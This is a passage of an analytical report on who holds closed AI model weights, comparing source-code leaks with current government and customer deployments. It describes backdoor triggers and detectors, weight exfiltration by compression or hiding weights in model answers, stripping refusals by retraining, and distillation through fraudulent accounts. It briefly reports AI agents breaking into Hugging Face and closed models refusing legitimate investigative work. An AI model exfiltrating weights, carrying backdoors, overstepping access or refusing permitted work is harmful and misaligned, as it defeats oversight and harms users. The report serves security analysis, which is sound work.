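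Andrew Fife of Cycode, a security company, had already warned in a blog post quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Source Code Exposed* that programmers often write login details into code because they assume only colleagues will see them. Microsoft later checked the repositories the intruders had reached and found no working credentials for its live services. That answers Fife's concern for this breach, though Microsoft was checking its own code.

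Microsoft had been less relaxed about disclosure in 2002, when one of its executives, Jim Allchin, testified in the American antitrust case that disclosing some technical details of Windows could endanger national security. The company had an interest in taking each position, since in 2002 it was resisting an order to share more with competitors, and in 2020 it was reassuring customers after a break-in.

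The leaks mostly support the later view. The 2004 leak led to one reported attack on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Symantec's advice on pcAnywhere is evidence against it, but that advice concerned a neglected older program. Companies that find and fix flaws quickly probably lose little security when their code leaks, although they may lose trade secrets. They still need to keep flaws secret until they fix them.

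### Microsoft's alerts to security firms

Microsoft deliberately shares such flaws with selected security firms through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that the firms' products can block attacks from the first day. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, put the usual lead time at two weeks, though some members got as little as 24 hours. Members sign a confidentiality agreement and promise not to take part in attacks.

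In March 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows's remote-desktop feature appeared online. Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) confirmed that members of the programme had received details of the flaw in advance. The researcher who found it, Luigi Auriemma, had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and passes them to vendors. Auriemma and the Initiative both denied being the source of the leak. SecurityWeek reported that the published code contained markers used by Microsoft's security response team, so it had evidently passed through Microsoft.

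That May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft would not say how it had identified the firm or what the firm had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders can verify that the leaked material came from Microsoft, but they have to rely on Microsoft's account of DPTech's breach.

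Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members after attacks on Exchange servers in 2021, Claims Journal reported. Suspicion returned in July 2025, when hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The dates looked damning:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Microsoft gets the details |
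| 24 June to 7 July | Microsoft sends its partners three alerts |
| 7 July | First known attacks |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases fixes, which turn out to be incomplete |
| 21 July | Microsoft completes the fixes |

The attacks started before the first fix came out, so the hackers can't have learned of the flaws by studying it. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative also noted that their method already got round the fix released the next day. "A leak happened here somewhere," he said, Paganini reports. The hackers might have known what the fix would cover, or the fix may have been so narrow that it missed a method they had worked out independently.

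If there was a leak, it could have come from someone connected with the contest rather than from a partner. Microsoft also had engineers in China maintaining the affected version of SharePoint. ProPublica, which revealed this, found it unclear whether any of them had a role in the attacks. Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories" and has not publicly named a culprit.

In July, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that, like China, require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general description of a flaw when the fix comes out. The change became public in August. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, treats the change as apparent confirmation that Beijing passes the alerts to its hackers. The decision shows only that Microsoft considered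 the risk too high, and it would have been sensible even if the leak came from somewhere else.

Investigators could get better evidence by looking for attacks that used the same flaws before 24 June, since the alerts could not have been the source of those. Microsoft could also put a different unused value in each partner's copy of the sample code. If the code turned up in an attack, the value would show whose copy it was, unless the hackers had rewritten the code.

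### LLaMA and Mistral

Developers have also lost control of model weights through outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recall the files from people who had downloaded them, and programmers were soon running the smaller models on laptops.

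Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It has not publicly named the person who posted the link, who was probably an approved applicant or got the files from one. In June, two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of releasing the model. A month later, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, so it evidently did not consider the leak a disaster.

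The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from Mistral, a French developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older model. The copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight less precisely to save space. It was also watermarked, which may have helped Mistral trace it, though Mensch did not say so.

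Mensch joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and the company left the files online. It might have reacted differently if the customer's employee had leaked its best model.

No customer or partner appears to have publicly leaked the weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders seem to have held such weights.

### How often do custodians leak?

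Estimating how often custodians leak requires knowing how many there are and how long they have held the material. Microsoft's *Shared Source Initiative* page lists the types of organisation that can license source code, but not how many do.

The estimated risk of a leak depends heavily on the missing number of licensees. Suppose a vendor knows of three leaks by licensees in ten years. With 1,000 licensees, the chance that a given licensee leaks within five years is about 0.15 per cent. With 50 licensees, it is about 3 per cent. If the vendor learns of only one leak in five, these figures rise to about 0.75 and 15 per cent. Owners of a valuable secret might accept a 0.15 per cent risk, but few would accept 15 per cent.

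The figure of one leak in five is invented, but many leaks by companies probably go undetected, as thefts from government agencies can. Symantec learned of the 2006 theft because hackers boasted about having its code, and Marks learned of the Coffee County copying because Hall boasted to her. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were public from the start because someone wanted to share the models.

An average would also hide large differences between custodians. Mainsoft had Windows source code on its own development machine, whereas visitors to Microsoft's Transparency Centers read it on Microsoft's computers. No leak from those centers is publicly known, perhaps because the rooms are secure or because few people use them. Microsoft could help outsiders judge by publishing the number of licensees and suspected leaks for each type of access, without naming anyone, but it does not appear to have done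 so.

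## How closed model weights are placed with outside parties today

Cloud companies are the main outside custodians of closed weights. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through a service called Bedrock. According to its documentation, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot access.

Since 2024, developers have also let a few closed models run on computers or networks that a government or another customer controls. Public information about these arrangements mostly covers what the customer may do with the model, with much less about who can copy the weights.

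### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a joint effort with Microsoft and a model that scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share. By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 there (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory planned to use the machine for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages.

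A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. A classified network can't send queries to OpenAI's servers over the internet, so the laboratory almost certainly has a copy of the weights. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory appears to have said publicly who can copy the weights, whether the laboratory encrypts them in storage, or what happens to the old weights when a new model arrives.

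OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. This work should give OpenAI some idea of how scientists use the model, but reviewing research projects would not reveal an administrator copying the weights.

Los Alamos has long experience of guarding secrets, although Wen Ho Lee copied weapon codes there onto tapes. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3, so a leak of o3 would harm the company less now than in 2025. It is unclear whether Los Alamos has received any of the newer models.

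### Gemini on the customer's own hardware

Google offers models that customers can run on their own premises. In spring 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model that companies would be able to run this way. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer this for their latest models at the time.

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, updated in July 2026, the customer buys, installs and maintains the servers, which must match a configuration Google has certified. Google supplies, installs and manages the software. The customer's programs send requests to an address on the local network, so the customer's data stays on the premises. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines.

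On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory, including a model's weights. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server cannot read. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has started. The owner of the weights can check that statement remotely and send the decryption key only if the software is unaltered. This makes theft harder but not impossible for someone with physical access to the server. In 2025, academic researchers connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of servers with recent Intel and AMD processors and extracted secret keys.

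Confidential computing could prevent a leak like Mistral's, in which a customer's employee passed on the weights. But Google's overview does not explain who can read the Gemini weights or whether Google withholds a key until it has checked the software.

Cirrascale, which sells the system as a service, advertises that the models run "fully within your control". This claim seems overstated for the connected version, because Google manages the software. The advertising focuses on keeping the customer's data private and includes no specific promise about the weights. In places it describes Gemini as running inside Cirrascale's infrastructure, so Cirrascale, rather than Google or the customer, may hold the weights.

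Cirrascale also offers an air-gapped version. Google could not remotely check the software on such a system or withdraw a key if the customer stopped paying. It would need another safeguard, such as a licence that expires unless someone renews it on site.

### Claude on American defence networks

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced the fullest public account of who controls a closed model after delivery. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using special versions called Claude Gov. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went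 to court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Once Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each query a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two restrictions were therefore only contractual.

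Much of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector sales and services, and the company had an interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government did not contradict him, though it knew the networks well enough to do so. An awkward admission by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports Ramasamy's account. When Bloomberg News asked whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

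Anthropic has much more control over models it runs itself. It suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's order of June 2026, but it could not have suspended the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

The government at first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, warned in a memo of 2 March that it might try to do so, and he repeated the claim in a declaration on 17 March. A week later he submitted another declaration, which discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

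Anthropic answered the original claim in April in a 96-page filing to the appeals court in Washington (Gulf News, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*). The company said it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before using them. Government lawyers later told the California court that access after deployment was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

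Their remaining worry was that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. The US Commerce Department had made a similar argument about Kaspersky's updates. But a new Claude model replaces the old one completely, and only after the cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested it. These tests examine how the model responds to realistic prompts, so they could miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare prompt triggers. Any developer's model has this problem, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models.

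### Two courts disagree

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also held that the law Hegseth had cited is about sabotage by an adversary, and that the Pentagon had no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of that.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought Claude's training could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The majority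 also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to issue updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court had considered what seems to be the same incident and noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

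On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation stands.

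The ruling creates a dilemma for developers that place models with governments. Anthropic lost even though it had no technical control over the copies of Claude it delivered, because training had already shaped how the model behaves. An off switch would have protected its weights better, much as the United States can stop sending an ally new keys for a cipher machine. But it would also have given the Pentagon good reason to fear being cut off.

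### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes but kept the right to build in technical safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. The models were to run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field such as autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also place engineers alongside government staff.

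The cloud rule seems intended mainly to keep the models out of weapons. It should also protect the weights, because an enemy can capture a drone or a field computer much more easily than a data centre. But the reported terms don't specify who runs the data centres or whether OpenAI can withdraw a model from them.

The Intercept obtained a contract amendment, also dated 27 February, that confirms the engineers' role. They can work even at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces. The engineers might notice a misuse that Anthropic had no way of seeing, though secrecy rules would presumably limit what they could tell colleagues without clearances. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would learn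 of a breach.

The public answers to the five questions about custody are uneven:

| | OpenAI at Los Alamos | Gemini on customer hardware | Claude on defence networks | OpenAI on defence networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the developer? | Almost certainly the weights | The weights, in confidential virtual machines | The weights | Probably the weights |
| Who holds it? | The laboratory | The customer has the servers, and Google manages the software | The Pentagon, its contractors or their cloud providers | A cloud operator that the reported terms don't identify |
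| What may the holder do? | National security research | Send queries; other rights unclear | Any use the contract allowed | Any lawful use, within OpenAI's stated limits |
| How does the developer check? | Review of uses, and advice from cleared staff | Unclear | It can't | Engineers on site; other terms secret |
| What happens at the end? | Unclear | Unclear | The Pentagon removes the model | Unclear |

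Even Claude's removal is poorly documented. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon and its contractors have deleted the weights, or whether anyone has to certify the deletion in writing, as the California model protective order requires for source code. Anthropic can't check, because it has no access to the classified networks.

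### The right to change a model

A government that has the weights on its own network may still have no right to change them. In August 2025 the Defense Department published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, which advises its contracting officers. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the lawyer Roland Trope explains that the department wants licences to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives, in some cases without the original developer's help.

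The department learned the value of such rights by lacking them for some of its aircraft. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the armed forces lacked rights to technical data for several weapon systems, including the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter, which limited their freedom to change maintenance plans and save money. The rights the department usually seeks cover installing, operating and maintaining equipment and training people to use it, but generally not upgrading it.

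Suppose the army uses a model to recognise vehicles in drone footage, and an enemy introduces a new tank. To train the model further on pictures of the tank, the army needs the weights, the right to change them, and the training code and settings, which a useful model escrow deposit also has to include. If the army may only run the model, it has to wait for the developer to update it, as Britain waits for American software before it can add missiles to its F-35s.

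It is unclear what the Defense Department has obtained from the leading AI developers. After a lawsuit, The Intercept received more than 400 pages of documents about the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes and brief the department on their models' performance. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military missions.

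The Intercept's article quotes no clause on who may hold, copy or retrain the weights. Such a clause may still exist, because the government blacked out many passages and in September had not yet released the documents on the other companies' classified deployments.

### Regulators and outside evaluators

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the act, or when the Commission is investigating Europe-wide risks. The Commission can request access through APIs, which are the interfaces other programs use to send queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons and a deadline for the request, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine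 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article doesn't mention weights. A regulator could argue that they fall under "further appropriate technical means", and a developer could reply that letting the Commission's experts run tests on the developer's own machines satisfies a right of access. It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power yet.

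Government institutes seem to test closed models without having their own copies of the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some closed models before release under voluntary agreements, and neither appears to have said that it receives the weights.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company appears to have promised the evaluators a copy of the weights. Evaluators inside a developer's offices have less need for a copy because they can run their tests on the developer's computers, much as officials compile Windows components on Microsoft's machines in a Transparency Center.

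## Where the comparison between code and weights breaks down

An official in one of Microsoft's Transparency Centers can read Windows line by line, but an evaluator learns almost nothing from reading a large model's weights. Several such differences limit what AI developers can learn from the history of sharing source code. Most make weights riskier to hand over than code, though a few make them safer.

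### The product and the recipe

A thief who steals source code still has to build the program, and even a legitimate escrow customer can fail at that. Weights, like a binary, are a finished product. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that to misuse a model, someone who holds its weights also needs only enough computing power to run it and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine in each calculation. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights file.

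A developer can give a customer a model's weights and keep the training code, training data and staff know-how that produced them. If the customer leaks the weights, rivals get that model but not the means to make its successor. Software vendors sell binaries and keep the source code for much the same reason, though a customer can train weights into something new much more easily than it can change a binary.

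The methods used to develop a model may be worth more than its weights, and they are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are also in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. An engineer who installs a model at a ministry could reveal a method in conversation, even if nobody copies the weights.

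### Testing instead of reading

Because inspectors can learn so little from reading the weights, inspecting a model mostly means testing how it behaves. Testers can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone could train a coding assistant to write secure programs unless the request contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, which would take about four years to try at a million tests a second.

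Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified backdoor triggers without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the two models had only about 360 million weights each, and the method failed on models trained to evade it. Those models still contained traces of the trigger, so a better method might succeed.

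Other detectors watch a model's internal calculations for signs of an abnormal answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With enough examples of a simple trigger, all the methods did well, most scoring above 0.94. On a trigger that depended on the context of the conversation, two common methods did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. Such detectors judge answers one at a time, so they suit a customer monitoring a model in use better than an inspector who must find the trigger beforehand. *BackFlush* (2026) adds that many existing detectors assume narrow, explicit triggers and depend on searches that take a lot of computation.

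This research can sometimes prove that a model has a backdoor, but it can't yet prove that a large model has none. Reading source code can't prove that software has none either, as Huawei's case showed. Checking that the delivered file matches the tested one is easier with weights than with source code. Weights don't need to be compiled, so a customer can establish something like binary equivalence by comparing two short digital fingerprints. The customer also has to check the software and standing instructions around the model, because they affect its answers too.

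### A model has to be unlocked to run

An escrow agent can keep source code sealed for years, but it can keep weights sealed only while nobody uses the model, because a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them.

Confidential computing narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A 2025 Anthropic white paper describes how the technique could protect weights while they are in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around the AI chips because their memory holds unencrypted data during a calculation. The draft also notes that vendors of commercial systems don't claim to stop physical attacks. A customer with the chips in its own building is well placed to attempt such an attack.

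Cipher machines have a similar weakness, since they hold a usable key while they work. But if a machine is captured, its owner can change the key. A developer can refuse to unlock its model the next time the customer starts it, but this doesn't disable a copy that someone has already taken from memory.

### Safeguards and stolen copies

When source code leaks, attackers may find flaws in it and exploit them in other people's copies of the program. The vendor can repair those copies, and Microsoft has said it designs its defences as if attackers already knew the code. When weights leak, the danger comes from the stolen copy itself, which the developer can't update or recall.

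The developer also can't rely on its safeguards once someone copies the weights. The copy doesn't include the filters the developer placed around the model, and further training or direct changes to the weights can remove the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on published weights "effectively meaningless". A thief with a closed model's weights would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded a published model.

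After sharing the weights, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do this because the queries passed through its own systems.

Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because closed models had mistaken its work for an attack and refused to help. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a letter that open weights help people find and fix vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for publishing some models, but it is little help to a developer that has judged a model too dangerous to publish and then loses control of the weights.

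### Imitating a model from its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training a weaker model on its answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. They allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which also reports that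 foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with U.S. models. Blocking suspicious accounts can't stop developers from buying these logs.

It is unclear how much the imitators gain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Imitations also tend to be clearly worse than the original.

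Programmers have long imitated software without copying its code. Compaq did this in 1982 with the IBM PC's built-in software, the BIOS, but its engineers had to write the new version themselves. In distillation, the original model generates the data used to train the new one.

The agencies advise developers to look for unusual patterns of use and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected imitators. Altering answers would also harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected. Both measures require the developer to see the queries, and Anthropic can't see those made on the Pentagon's networks. A customer allowed to run a model on its own premises, but do nothing else with it, could therefore collect millions of answers unnoticed, however well the hardware protected the weights.

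### How long a theft takes

The weights of a large model take up much more space than source code, which helps the defender because they take longer to steal. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. By comparison, 50 million lines of source code at 40 characters a line take up only 2 gigabytes.

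A thief can shrink the weights first. Companies that compress models for everyday use need the smaller version to run well immediately, but a thief can repair the damage later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that this makes a file 16 to 100 times smaller. They started from two bytes per parameter, so the saving on a one-byte model would be about half as large:

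| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, uncompressed (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Weights, 8 times smaller | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Weights, 50 times smaller | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 50 million lines of source code | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |

The lower row of compressed weights is speculative. The best result came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 1.6 per cent after 16-fold compression and repair. A model with 7 billion parameters, which got much less repair training, scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with about 70 for the original, according to its developer. The estimates for larger models are based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and nobody tested repaired versions of those models.

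Even modest compression helps a thief who has to go slowly to avoid attention. Suppose a thief hides the weights in a model's ordinary answers and needs 180 days to get them out. If the defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the thief has a 16 per cent chance of finishing. Compressing the file eightfold shortens the theft to about 23 days and raises that chance to 80 per cent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) observes that a model's traffic is fairly predictable, which helps defenders, but that customers expect to send it a huge number of queries, which makes a thief harder to spot.

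These figures matter less when the thief works for the custodian. A 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and copying the file to a fast drive takes about 17 minutes. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had about 50 terabytes of data at home.

The thief also needs hardware that can run the model. A trillion one-byte parameters take up a terabyte of fast memory, roughly what a server with eight high-end AI chips has. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, though anyone can rent one by the hour. The expense would stop a curious employee with a laptop, but not a rival company or a foreign state.

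### How fast the value fades

A stolen model loses commercial value as rivals catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Later evidence is less exact. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in July 2026, Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, still lagged behind the leading American models. CBS News reported that Moonshot agreed, but said its model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot chose that comparison, so the American lead may be longer in other skills, but it is probably still only months.

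If rivals need six months to match a model, a leak on its first day could take away six months of the developer's advantage, while a leak in the fifth month could take away about one. Source code usually keeps its value longer, because parts of a program can stay in use for decades.

A developer may lose its commercial reason to guard an old model well before a leak becomes harmless. A model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen will still be able to do so in five years, when cheaper chips will let more people run it. But RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its weights are public. Much the same is true once someone publishes an equally capable model. The danger also falls as defences improve, though software companies can fix a flaw much faster than governments can develop and distribute a vaccine.

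### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common way to describe how well someone protects weights. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts and identified 38 ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company. Its five levels describe which attackers a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
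|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

At the time, RAND said that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". A group of security specialists from AI companies, government and data centres has since drafted a standard, published by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026, that is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. One of its main proposals is to keep weights in isolated enclaves whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to copy the weights out. RAND's experts had disagreed over whether such limits work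 and whether honest users could tolerate them.

Actual security seems to be well behind. In an undated talk, *Security*, the draft's lead author guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the first level that covers insiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that proven technology could already support much safer data centers for running models, though they would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. A classified laboratory could probably accept those restrictions more easily than a bank.

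A developer's security level protects only the copies it holds. If it reaches SL4 and places the weights with a customer at SL2, a thief will target the customer. Some government networks may be safer than the developer's, since SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret material. But a CIA task force found lax security on the network from which Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools.

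### What carries over

None of these differences makes people more trustworthy. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model much as Schulte leaked the CIA's tools, by copying files he could already reach. RAND explains that a spy can also recruit a loyal employee by posing as someone whose goals the employee shares, such as a campaigner for openness. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. A customer that runs the model itself adds its own administrators to the number of people with access.

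Onward transfer is also as much of a problem for weights as it was for Boeing's files in Australia. A customer might give a contractor a compressed or further-trained version of a model, or an imitation trained on its answers. American arms export agreements cover anything the recipient makes from the shared data, and a contract for weights would need similar wording to cover these versions. Brown and colleagues found that hiding a watermark in the weights takes few resources and is a fairly robust way to trace a stolen copy, but it helps only after a leak and if the copy is found.

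An inventory of files would not reveal that someone had copied the weights, just as inventories did not expose John Walker's copying. Detecting a copy requires a record of who read the file and how much of it they read. On a customer's network, the customer keeps that record, and the developer may have no right to see it.

A developer can sue a bank that breaks its contract, but it has far less power over a defence ministry that won't let outsiders onto its network. Microsoft also had little power over the foreign agencies that read Windows source code, but it kept the code on its own computers.
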